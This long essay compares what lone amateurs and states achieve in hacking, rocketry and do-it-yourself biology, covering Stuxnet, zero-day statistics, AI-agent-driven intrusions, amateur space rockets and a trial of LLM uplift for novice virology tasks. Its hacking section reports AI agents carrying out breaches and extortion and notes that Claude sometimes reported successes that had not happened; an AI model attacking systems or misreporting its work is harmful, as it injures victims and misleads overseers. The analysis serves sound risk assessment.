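Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, combined all three capabilities. The United States and Israel probably made it, though neither has officially admitted it. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where centrifuges spun at carefully controlled speeds. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the worm travelled partly on USB drives. It changed the speed of the centrifuges only if it found a particular arrangement of Siemens controllers and motor drives. While it did so, the operators' screens showed normal readings recorded earlier. It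 may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

Symantec, a security company that analyzed Stuxnet, estimated that five to ten core developers had worked on it for about six months, along with testers and managers. A rich individual could have paid ten programmers for that long, but the developers also had to know how Natanz had arranged its equipment, and they almost certainly needed similar equipment to test on. Such knowledge normally comes from an intelligence service, and few private individuals have uranium centrifuges.

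Stuxnet also escaped, reaching about 100,000 computers. Its makers presumably did not want this, since the spread led to its discovery. The sabotage code stayed inactive on machines without the right equipment, so the makers lost control of where the worm went but, unlike Morris, not of its effect.

They may not have been the first to attempt such precise sabotage. According to a digest in *AI创业新闻聚合* (2026), an automated news page, researchers at the security company SentinelOne have described a 2005 program called fast16, designed to introduce the same errors into high-precision calculations on every computer in a facility. The public did not hear of it for about 21 years, so the known history of hacking, like that of cryptography, probably understates what governments had done and when.

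WannaCry, in May 2017, depended on a tool made by the NSA. The agency had discovered a flaw in Windows and written an exploit, a program that takes advantage of such a flaw. It reportedly used this exploit, EternalBlue, for more than five years. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. Four weeks later somebody combined it with ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files and demands payment for restoring them.

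The WannaCry ransomware spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of NHS trusts in England. The attackers made little more than $100,000, partly because they could not reliably tell which victims had paid. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped most of the spread by registering a web address in its code that turned out to be an off switch.

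The American and British governments later blamed North Korea, so state hackers were probably using another state's tool to commit a crime. Ordinary criminals used EternalBlue too, including to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. None of these attackers had matched the NSA, because a leak had given them only one of its capabilities, several years late, and none of its ability to stay hidden or limit the effect. Most of the victims could have protected themselves by installing a free software update.

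### Who exploits unknown flaws today

Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before its maker has released any repair. Security researchers call such a flaw a zero-day. Zero-days are scarce and expensive, so their users are likely to have either unusual skill or a good deal of money. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 of them in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Google could say who was probably responsible for 42 of the 90, and The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) gives the breakdown:

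| Confirmed or likely user | Zero-days in 2025 | Share of the 42 attributed | Share of all 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spyware companies and their customers | 18 | 43% | 20% |
| State espionage groups | 15 | 36% | 17% |
| Financially motivated groups | 9 | 21% | 10% |
| Unknown | 48 | – | 53% |

Clement Lecigne, a Google engineer, told The Record that most of the spyware companies Google tracks sell mainly to states. On that basis, states or their suppliers accounted for 33 of the 42 attributed flaws, or 79%. The breakdown has no category for individuals, so a lone attacker might be among the nine financially motivated cases or the 48 unknown ones without being identified.

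The 79% is much less certain than it looks because it leaves out the 48 unattributed flaws. States and their suppliers could have been behind anywhere from 37% of all 90 flaws, if they were behind none of those 48, to 90%, if they were behind all of them. Attribution is also a matter of judgment, and several groups may use the same flaw. In July 2025, a Russian criminal group exploited a flaw that another Russian group, known for both crime and espionage, seems to have been using at the same time.

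Google can count only the flaws that somebody detects and discloses. Attacks on routers and firewalls, which state groups favour, are probably undercounted because these devices usually lack the monitoring software that would reveal an intrusion. The spyware companies' share may be too high because they often combine three or more flaws to break into one phone, and each flaw counts separately. Google attributed five zero-days to North Korea in 2024 and none in 2025, but that doesn't mean North Korea stopped using them.

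The count also records who used a flaw, which may not be who found it. Independent researchers can sell flaws to brokers or spyware companies, and the table would credit the buyer even if a single researcher had done all the difficult work. Individuals may therefore be better at finding zero-days than the table suggests, but the buyer is usually the one with the means to turn a flaw into a lasting operation.

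### One person with AI agents

A lone intruder could once examine only so many systems in a day. AI agents, models that can use other software and carry out long tasks on their own, have loosened this limit considerably.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) disclosed an early case. In July 2025 one user of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, targeted at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, according to The Hacker News (2025). The user stole data and threatened to publish it. The Japan Times (2025) reports ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000. In an interview quoted by OODA Loop, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that a single person could now do what had once taken a team, but he was talking about people who were already sophisticated.

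Later cases involved less skilled people. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group gained access to more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), an account by Amazon's security staff, rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker relied on weak passwords and used no flaw in the devices. The attacker's notes recorded repeated failures against better-protected targets, after which the attacker moved on to others.

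Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an even less skilled attacker, whose case researchers at OALABS reconstructed from more than 1,000 recorded AI sessions. He gave the agent vague instructions and left it to work out the rest. He also asked it to help edit his CV, which had his full name on it. He breached at least 14 companies, but the logs contain no confirmation that he made any money.

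Accounts of a larger theft, from Mexican government bodies, disagree on how many people were involved. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes one unknown hacker who took tax and voter information over about a month. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) describes a small group that breached nine agencies over two and a half months. Both rely on the same security company, Gambit Security, so the case is weak evidence about what one person can do alone.

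The best-documented large case began on 25 September 2026, when a Chinese-speaking hacker gave AI agents fewer than 100 characters of instructions and set them to attack shopping websites in four countries. Within about three weeks, the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into those of more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere, according to the Reuters story in Claims Journal, *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). Snorre Fagerland, the researcher who discovered the campaign, estimated that the models cost about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours.

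The harm may have been smaller than the number of companies suggests. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. Deere had no indication that anyone had reached sensitive information, and another victim, SharkNinja, said the affected site held only product support material. But Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, was impressed by some of the agents' work. When they found no weakness in one company's main application, they looked for related systems and spent hours on a subtle flaw in one of them. The attacker in the AWS case, eight months earlier, could not adapt this way. The two cases involved different people and targets, but they suggest that the attacker's skill is becoming less of a limit.

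Some of these individuals broke into more victims' systems than a known state campaign did with similar tools. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, that used Claude to do most of the work. Anthropic says the targets included large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group attacked about 30 organisations and succeeded against only a few, according to the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. Claude also sometimes reported successes that had not happened. The hacker of September 2026 succeeded against roughly 8% of targets, which may not be very different from the group's rate. But the group had chosen organisations whose secrets it wanted, while the individual could break into any shop that happened to be vulnerable.

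There is little sign that individuals have matched states at staying hidden inside networks. American agencies reported in 2024 that one Chinese state group had kept its access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. By contrast, Amazon's staff found their attacker's plans on a publicly accessible server, Fagerland watched his attacker through an exposed control program, and the man with the CV left his whole working directory on a victim's machine. These cases are a biased sample, since careful attackers leave less for researchers to find, and a skilled individual using AI quietly might not appear in any of these reports.

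The cases also include nothing like Stuxnet. Criminals can steal data and extort victims almost anywhere, so an attacker who meets a good defence loses little by moving on. On the public evidence, most of these people became much faster at ordinary crime without matching the better state groups. Ordinary crime still does serious harm to its victims. Gambit Security documented another AI-driven campaign in 2026 in which thieves took at least 600,000 credit card records from 25 companies.

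Criminals with more experience have used AI for harder work. In May 2026 Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working exploit for a zero-day. The Next Web quotes Google as crediting the group with "a strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group planned to use the exploit on a mass scale, but its own errors probably interfered. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated another 2026 case in which AI agents searched for targets and started attacks by themselves, but the confirmed damage came from the hacker's manual work.

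So far AI seems to have increased the speed of attacks more than the supply of zero-days. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. This count is wider than Google's 90 zero-days because it includes flaws that already had a fix. Google's researchers attribute the increase mainly to the rapid exploitation of serious flaws and saw no "flood of new zero-days". Over the same months, disclosures by researchers and companies rose from 5,045 a month to 10,740. Each disclosure lets defenders fix a flaw but also shows attackers where to look, and organisations that take weeks to install fixes now run a greater risk.

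Defenders also have AI agents. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face used an open-weight model to help fight off an attack by an autonomous agent, according to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026). *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that state groups are adopting the technology too. An individual who can attack ten times as many companies as before is therefore not necessarily any closer to matching a state.

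## Rocketry: how far skill goes without capital

Rocketry is a good test of how far skill can go without much money. Unlike a hacker, who can retry a failed attack a minute later on the same computer, a rocket builder whose motor bursts has to pay for another one. Even so, for a few years between the world wars, skilled builders with little money got further in rocketry than any army had.

### When outsiders led

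On 16 March 1926 Robert Goddard, a physics professor at Clark University, launched the first liquid-fuel rocket. It burned petrol and liquid oxygen, which release far more energy per kilogram than gunpowder, and rose 41 feet in a flight of two and a half seconds. The Smithsonian had given Goddard $5,000 in 1917. From 1930 the Guggenheim family paid for a workshop in New Mexico and a small crew, and his highest flight there, in 1937, reached about 2.5 kilometres. Goddard had a salary and grants, so he was not an amateur. But nobody had assigned him the problem, and he was more than seven years ahead of any state programme.

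A German club, the Verein für Raumschiffahrt (Society for Space Travel), had less money but more people, perhaps a thousand members at its peak. In 1930 some members took over a disused ammunition dump in Berlin as a launch site. Unemployed craftsmen worked there in exchange for housing, and companies donated materials. Within two years the club's liquid-fuel rockets were reaching altitudes above one kilometre.

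Frank Malina, a graduate student at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), began testing rocket motors in a dry riverbed in 1936 with Jack Parsons, a self-taught chemist, and Ed Forman, a mechanic. Malina's professor, Theodore von Kármán, let them use his laboratory but could not pay them, and another student's offer of $1,000 greatly increased their budget.

### How armies absorbed the amateurs

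Amateur groups good enough to interest an army usually didn't stay amateur. In 1932, German officers watched the Berlin club launch a rocket at an army range. The rocket flew badly, and the army declined to fund the club. But the army hired one of its members, a 20-year-old student named Wernher von Braun, gave him a test site and supported his doctorate, which it kept secret. The club broke up within about two years, and several other members later went to work for von Braun.

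Germany's rocket programme produced the V-2, a missile that weighed 12.5 tonnes and could carry a warhead of about a tonne some 320 kilometres. In a vertical test in June 1944, a V-2 climbed to about 175 kilometres and became the first man-made object in space. Concentration camp prisoners built most of the missiles, and more people probably died making the V-2 than in its attacks on London, Antwerp and other cities. One common estimate of the programme's cost is $500 million in wartime dollars. Robert Goddard, who had only a handful of assistants, could not keep up.

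The Caltech group also moved into military work. In 1939 it received $1,000, and then $10,000, to develop rockets that would help heavily loaded military aircraft take off. By 1944 it had become the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), with army contracts worth millions. In Moscow, Sergei Korolev belonged to a volunteer group whose members joked that its initials stood for "group of engineers working for nothing". The Soviet military merged the group with one of its laboratories in 1933, and Korolev later led the work that put Sputnik, the first satellite, into orbit in 1957. The first American satellite followed four months later, on a rocket from von Braun's team with upper stages from JPL.

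By the time anyone reached orbit, some of the best amateurs of the early 1930s were running state programmes on both sides of the Cold War. Their skill had been essential, but the lead passed to the states that funded the work. When institutions hire the leading outsiders, the historical record also becomes harder to interpret, because the outsiders' later successes count as the institutions'.

### The modern record

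In rocketry, "amateur" usually means neither commercial nor military, so it includes university-backed student teams. In May 2004, GoFast became the first amateur rocket to pass 100 kilometres, the usual boundary of space. The Civilian Space eXploration Team's *GoFast Rocket Maximum Altitude Verification* (2005) gives its peak as 72 miles, or 116 kilometres. The team's roughly 30 members included teachers, a retired stuntman and, according to Boing Boing's *lift off* (2004), "honest-to-goodness rocket scientists". Protein's *T-1* puts the cost at tens of thousands of dollars and adds that the motor of the team's previous rocket exploded three seconds after launch in 2002.

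Students at the University of Southern California (USC) founded their rocket laboratory in 2005 and first reached space in 2019, with Traveler IV. Their Aftershock II went much higher in October 2024. *Aftershock II Apogee Analysis* (Johns, Brophy and colleagues, 2024) combines readings from several onboard instruments and calculates a peak of 143 ± 8 kilometres and a top speed of 3,602 miles per hour.

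| Date | Rocket | Builders | Peak altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1944 | V-2 (test) | German army | about 175 km |
| May 2004 | GoFast | About 30 volunteers | 116 km |
| April 2019 | Traveler IV | USC students | 104 km |
| 2022 | MESOS | One hobbyist, with helpers at the launch | 89 km |
| October 2024 | Aftershock II | USC students | 143 km |
| January 2025 | Two-stage rocket | Cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy | 150 km |
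| April 2025 | Meraki II | One designer and three partners | 122 km |
| April 2026 | Daybreak | USC students | 102 km |
| April 2026 | Meraki III | Meraki II's designer and supporters | about 110 km |
| August 2026 | Polaris (liquid fuel) | University of Waterloo students | 19 km |

GoFast passed 100 kilometres almost exactly 60 years after the V-2 did. No amateur has matched the V-2's 175 kilometres, so that lag is already over 82 years. Amateurs are further behind with liquid fuel, which the V-2 used. A solid-fuel motor is little more than a tube of propellant with a nozzle, but a liquid-fuel rocket needs tanks, valves and some way of forcing two fluids into the engine at the right rate. Polaris set the amateur record for liquid fuel at 63,497 feet, or 19 kilometres, nearly 84 years after a V-2 reached about 85 kilometres in October 1942.

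These lags somewhat overstate the difficulty, because few hobbyists were trying to reach space for most of that time and the law limits how high they may go. American rules treat a rocket as amateur only if it cannot rise more than 150 kilometres above the ground. That limit may be why USCRPL's *spaceshot 2024*, the USC laboratory's page on Aftershock II, gives a design altitude of 149 kilometres, and why the West Point rocket reached 149.6.

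Altitude overstates the amateurs' achievement in other ways too. Aftershock II was almost exactly as fast as a V-2, but it weighed 146 kilograms at launch and carried no warhead. The record-holders are also far ahead of other enthusiasts. Colorado School of Mines' *Mines student club sends 2-stage rocket into record books* reports a flight to 43,476 feet, about 13 kilometres, which put the school among the ten universities in the world with the highest flights.

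Few of these builders worked alone. Johns and colleagues thank corporate sponsors and USC's engineering school, which provided continued funding. *Waterloo's student rocketry team breaks a world record* (University of Waterloo, 2026) describes a team of about 100 students with access to a university machine shop and help from technicians. The West Point cadets belong to a military institution, and Scardigno thanks the Office of Naval Research for its support in *West Point's Hypersonic Rocket Team sets record-breaking rocket launch* (2025). The cadets' record is amateur only in a very loose sense, and their 6-kilometre lead over Aftershock II is within the margin of error for USC's figure.

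The two cases closest to a lone amateur are more impressive. Kip Daugirdas reported on a hobbyists' forum that his two-stage rocket, MESOS, had reached 293,488 feet (89 kilometres) after work from 2020 to 2022. He had two helpers at the launch pad and had thought failure was the most likely result.

Ethan Kosoof, a New Zealand amateur, sent a rocket to space after five years of work on it. He and his partners paid for the rocket, Meraki II, themselves, according to 1News' *Kiwi-built amateur rocket reaches space* (2025), though their rocketry club lent the launch gantry and firing system. 1News gives a top speed of Mach 5.6, or "around 1.9 kilometres a second", but that conversion uses the speed of sound at sea level. In the colder air where the rocket was flying, Mach 5.6 is nearer 1.7 kilometres per second, which is still slightly faster than Aftershock II. A determined individual with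 a few friends can therefore do about as well as a university team in amateur rocketry, as long as the only goal is altitude.

### Why reaching space is so much easier than reaching orbit

Aftershock II was back on the ground 17 minutes after launch. To stay up, it would have needed to travel sideways so fast that the Earth curved away beneath it as quickly as it fell. A falling object drops about 5 metres in its first second, and the Earth's surface curves down by 5 metres over about 8 kilometres. A spacecraft in low orbit therefore has to travel at about 7.8 kilometres per second.

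Aftershock II's top speed was 1.61 kilometres per second, about a fifth of the 7.8 kilometres per second needed for orbit. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so each kilogram in orbit has about 23 times as much kinetic energy as each kilogram of Aftershock II had at its fastest (about 30 million joules, compared with 1.3 million).

The propellant needed grows faster still, because a rocket has to lift the propellant that it will burn later. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the relevant formula in 1903:

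change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which grows slowly, so each further gain in speed multiplies the required starting mass. USCRPL's design figures for Aftershock II illustrate this.

1. The rocket weighed 146 kilograms at launch, of which 90 were propellant. Dividing the motor's total impulse, 229,212 newton-seconds, by those 90 kilograms gives an exhaust speed of about 2,550 metres per second.
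2. After burning its propellant, the rocket weighed 56 kilograms. 146 ÷ 56 is 2.6, and the natural logarithm of 2.6 is 0.96.
3. Multiplying 2,550 by 0.96 gives about 2,440 metres per second. Gravity and air resistance account for most of the difference between this and the 1,610 that the rocket achieved.

Reaching orbit takes about 9,400 metres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. At Aftershock II's exhaust speed, the starting mass would have to be about 40 times the final mass. Everything except propellant (the casing, nozzle, electronics and payload) could then make up only 2.5% of the rocket's starting mass, compared with 38% in Aftershock II.

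Nobody can build a solid-fuel rocket casing that light, so designers use stages, which drop off when empty. If each of three stages provides a third of the speed and hardware makes up a tenth of each stage's full mass, the rocket weighs about 100 kilograms at launch for every kilogram it puts into orbit. That is possible, but the stages would have to be much better engineered than Aftershock II was, and the upper ones have to ignite at high altitude, where nobody can inspect them.

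Steering leaves just as little room for error. Amateur rockets mostly rely on fins, which don't work in a near vacuum, but an orbital rocket has to turn on its side and do much of its accelerating there. If it enters orbit at 200 kilometres but is 1% too slow, the far side of its orbit will be about 260 kilometres lower, below the Earth's surface. If it is heading one degree too high or too low, the lowest point of its orbit will be at about 85 kilometres, where the air will bring it down.

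The smallest rocket ever to put a satellite into orbit, Japan's SS-520-5, weighed 2.6 tonnes, about 18 times as much as Aftershock II. It launched a satellite of about 3 kilograms in 2018. Japan's space agency built it from a research rocket it had flown before, and the first attempt, a year earlier, still failed.

### What has stopped amateurs

No amateur group has reached orbit with its own rocket. In 2008 the British biologist Paul Dear announced the N-Prize, which offered £9,999.99 to anyone who could put a satellite of less than 20 grams into orbit for under £1,000. Several teams registered, but the contest closed without a winner.

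However, amateurs have had satellites in orbit since 1961. That December, the US Air Force let a group of Californian radio hobbyists send up OSCAR 1, a small transmitter they had built themselves, in place of ballast on a rocket that was flying anyway. Amateurs therefore had a satellite in orbit just over four years after Sputnik, but 69 years after Sputnik they have still not launched one themselves.

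No amateur group is known to have built a precisely guided long-range rocket. Copenhagen Suborbitals, a Danish volunteer group, flew a guided rocket in 2013 that stayed within 180 metres of its intended path, but it rose only 8.2 kilometres. In 2003 Bruce Simpson, an engineer in New Zealand, tried to build a small cruise missile (a pilotless jet, not a rocket) for less than $5,000, and said the government had forced him to stop. Armed groups have made thousands of crude rockets in workshops, but the groups with accurate long-range missiles, such as the Houthis in Yemen, have generally had a state supplier. Someone who wants to steer a small load over a shorter distance no longer needs a rocket, because free hobby software can fly a cheap drone to a set of coordinates.

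Law helps keep amateurs out of orbit, particularly by restricting guidance technology. Many governments control missile technology, and commercial satellite-navigation receivers commonly stop working above certain speeds and heights to prevent their use in missiles. The USC students avoided this limit by building their own receiver. Getting permission to launch also takes time. Kosoof's group needed about six months to clear the airspace, and 1News quotes him as saying that the sheep station they used was "probably the only place" in New Zealand where they could have done it. But companies regularly obtain licences for orbital launches, so law cannot be the only obstacle.

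The harder problem seems to be paying for enough failures. USC's students took 14 years to reach space and another five to do so again. Waterloo's team lost its 2025 rocket along with most of the flight data. A New Zealand student team aimed for more than 120 kilometres with its rocket Into the Black II, which launched in 2021 but did not set the record it was meant to, according to MBIE's *High-altitude vehicles approved for launch*, a government register. An orbital rocket has more parts that can fail, and each attempt costs far more. Isar Aerospace, a German company whose founders came from a student rocket group, had raised more than €400 million before its first launch, which failed within a minute. Isar reached orbit on 5 September 2026, according to *Private German rocket makes history, reaches orbit from European soil* (Wall, 2026).

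Interest matters too, because people who badly want to build orbital rockets can now get paid for it. *Students Design and Build a Rocket to Carry Payloads to Space* (Bathurst, 2026) mentions that Sofia Pantoja, a leader of the Daybreak team, was leaving for SpaceX. Waterloo's recent graduates work at SpaceX, Rocket Lab and the Canada Rocket Company. Military money has also returned. *Launch Canada secures federal funding as Waterloo Rocketry breaks world altitude record* (Bamford, 2026) reports that Canada's defence research agency has begun to fund the student contest where Polaris flew. Institutions have never really stopped absorbing amateurs as they did in the 1930s, though the process is now much gentler and students can plan their careers around it.

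### SpaceX and Rocket Lab

SpaceX is the obvious objection to all this, because it did outpace institutions. Elon Musk had no experience building rockets when he founded it in 2002. In September 2008 its Falcon 1 became the first privately developed liquid-fuel rocket to reach orbit, and in December 2015 the company landed the booster of an orbital rocket upright after a launch, which no state agency had done.

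Musk was an outsider only in that he came from another industry. He put about $100 million of his own money into SpaceX, at least a thousand times what GoFast cost, and the company had around 160 employees by late 2005. The first three Falcon 1 launches failed, which nearly ended SpaceX and would have ended a group without that kind of money. By the time the fourth succeeded, the company had about 500 staff and a $278 million NASA agreement for work on a larger rocket. KQED's *aiming high* gives a later figure of 13,000 employees.

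Tom Mueller, who designed SpaceX's first engines, was building a large rocket engine with other hobbyists in his spare time when Musk met him. He also had well over a decade of professional experience at the aerospace company TRW. Musk found a talented man at an amateur rocket group and gave him a budget, as the German army had done with von Braun.

Peter Beck, the New Zealand founder of Rocket Lab, is a better example of an outsider. He has no degree, and worked at a government laboratory while building rocket engines and a rocket-powered bicycle. He told Maxim, in *How Rocket Lab Is Powering a Stratospheric Rise In The Space Race*, that his CV at the time was "devoid of any kind of actual qualification". In 2009 his small company launched a rocket that it said had reached space, but it didn't get to orbit until January 2018, after raising about $148 million from investors.

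## Do-it-yourself biology: knowing and being able to do

Laboratory biology costs far less than reaching orbit. A volunteer group can equip a basic laboratory for tens of thousands of dollars, often with second-hand machines, and scientific journals publish many of the methods. Yet amateurs have probably done worse in biology than in rocketry, which suggests that money and information are not the only obstacles. A common explanation is that biologists know a good deal that they cannot write down.

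### What written instructions leave out

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and mentoring and that written instructions do not convey. A protocol, the written procedure for an experiment, may include an instruction to mix a sample gently or to stop when the cells look healthy. An experienced technician knows how gently to mix and has seen thousands of healthy cells. A beginner has to guess, usually with a few drops of clear liquid that look the same whether or not the last step worked. According to Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, almost every step in biological work involves liquid, and people learn the unwritten details by watching somebody else. Mistakes also take longer to appear than in AI-assisted hacking. Someone growing cells may wait days to learn that the cells are dead, and then has to work out which step killed them.

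Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, describes an example from the Soviet weapons programme in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and extensive protocols to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not produce the weapon until the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three more years. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that some knowledge belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team separates, so no individual can possess all of it. If so, a lone amateur is at a disadvantage that written information cannot remove.

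Scientists at SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, think this argument overstates the barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole protocol takes weeks to months, learning to adapt one to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, so the basic skills are not rare. Jia and colleagues also argue that the simplest kinds of misuse would need only those skills.

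The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The staff in Kazakhstan were trying to run an industrial process, whereas Jia and colleagues are writing about a beginner following a documented procedure. Copying a standard experiment on a small scale is much easier than inventing something or manufacturing it.

### Community laboratories

The do-it-yourself biology movement, or DIYbio, dates from 2008, when Jason Bobe and Mackenzie Cowell started a group of that name in Massachusetts. Genspace opened a community laboratory in New York in 2010, and BioCurious opened one in California the next year. Members pay a fee to share benches and machines, and generally work with harmless organisms. They have always included professional biologists as well as artists, programmers and students. In a 2013 survey by the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, only 8% of respondents worked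 exclusively at home, so biologists working alone in a garage were unusual even within the movement.

These laboratories have been good at teaching and at making equipment cheaper. Two Californians, Josh Perfetto and Tito Jankowski, designed a DNA-copying machine that cost about $600 as a kit, when commercial machines cost thousands. Amateurs have also picked up some new techniques quickly. By 2016, about three years after scientists first published the use of CRISPR to edit bacterial genes, a small company called The ODIN was selling a kit for doing this at home with harmless bacteria. But customers got the biological ingredients ready-made, with instructions that somebody had already tested.

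Volunteers in the Open Insulin project attempted a harder task. Anthony Di Franco, a programmer with type 1 diabetes, helped start the project in 2015 at a community laboratory in Oakland, California. He and the other volunteers, some of them trained biologists, wanted to develop a freely available way to make insulin, which was very expensive in the United States. They raised about $16,000 from the public. Genentech, then a young company, and a research hospital had produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and Eli Lilly was selling it by the early 1980s. The volunteers started 37 years after that first production and had a published method to follow.

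They have reported progress in getting microbes to make insulin or its precursor, but they are not known to have supplied any patients. A medicine also has to be pure, sterile and the same strength in every dose, and its manufacturer has to prove this to a regulator. California also pursued cheap insulin, through a $50 million contract with Civica, a non-profit drug maker, and in 2025 announced that it would begin selling insulin pens in January 2026. The state started later than they did, with about 3,000 times as much money, and brought insulin to market first.

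Self-experimenters bypass regulatory review. In October 2017 Josiah Zayner, the founder of The ODIN, injected himself at a conference with DNA intended to edit a gene that limits muscle growth. Zayner had a doctorate in biophysics and had worked at NASA. His muscles did not noticeably grow, and he later said he regretted the example he had set. In February 2018 Aaron Traywick, who ran a small biohacking company and was not a scientist, injected himself on stage with an untested herpes treatment, and nobody has shown that it had any effect.

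Both men showed that a person can run an experiment without permission, but one person with no comparison group can rarely find out whether a treatment works. In December 2017, between the two injections, American regulators approved a gene therapy for an inherited form of blindness after its developers had compared treated patients with untreated ones.

The strongest case for the outsiders is the Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative, or RaDVaC, which Preston Estep, a geneticist with a Harvard doctorate, formed with several colleagues in March 2020. They designed a nasal vaccine against COVID-19 from short synthetic pieces of viral protein, took it themselves that spring, and published the recipe for others to use. About 20 people had taken it by July, including George Church, a well-known Harvard geneticist. RaDVaC first tried its vaccine in a person only weeks after Moderna, which gave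 its own to a first volunteer on 16 March.

Pfizer and BioNTech tested their vaccine in a trial of more than 40,000 people and reported in November 2020 that it was about 95% effective at preventing disease. RaDVaC never ran a trial of that kind, so it never found out whether its vaccine worked. Its founders were a small unpaid team, but they were not amateurs in the ordinary sense, because several had spent years in institutions acquiring the skills they used.

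### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, had thousands of members and, by common estimates, hundreds of millions of dollars. Seiichi Endo, a former graduate student in virology at Kyoto University, led its biological work. In the early 1990s the group tried several times to spread botulinum toxin or anthrax bacteria in and around Tokyo. Nobody is known to have died in these attempts, and one batch of bacteria turned out to be a harmless strain. The group also made a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, and killed 13 people with it on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

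Money and a trained leader were therefore not enough, but a lack of tacit knowledge is only one possible reason. The group worked in haste and secrecy under an erratic leader. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley lists it among the programmes whose history suggests that the threat of discovery alone can make people stop work, move equipment or destroy material. The failure of one badly run programme is also weak evidence about what a careful one could do.

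In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines for decades at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

The finding is still disputed. The FBI had earlier focused on another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government later paid him a settlement of several million dollars. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. A panel that reviewed Ivins's psychiatric records found the circumstantial case against him persuasive. If the FBI was right, the sender was an employee using an institution's equipment and materials.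 Any other sender would probably have needed similar access, because only a limited number of laboratories held that strain.

### Novices in a laboratory

These stories do not show how high the barrier is, because nobody counted the people who tried something at home and gave up. Active Site, a research non-profit, did count the people who gave up in a randomised trial it ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants had at most two weeks' laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Active Site let 77 of them use the internet and the best large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

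The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The staff set goals but gave no protocols, and participants had to work out which materials to ask for. The three core tasks used a harmless virus and represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

| Task | Completed with AI | Completed with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
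| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The difference on the last line could easily be due to chance. Two more finishers in the AI group would have put that group ahead, at 7.8%. The trial's designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished in either group that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds of success.

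The results for the intermediate steps are more favorable to AI. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, more of the AI group than the comparison group succeeded. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17.) These results aren't independent, since anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones, and an early lead tends to carry through. But the AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible.

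Nine novices completed all three core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher, and five of them had no AI. For lone amateurs, this result matters more than the averages. In the internet group, about nine people produced the virus and about 14 assembled the DNA. If success at one task were unrelated to success at the other, we would expect fewer than two people to manage both, but five did. Ability or persistence seems to have been concentrated in a few people, and any assessment of misuse has to consider them.

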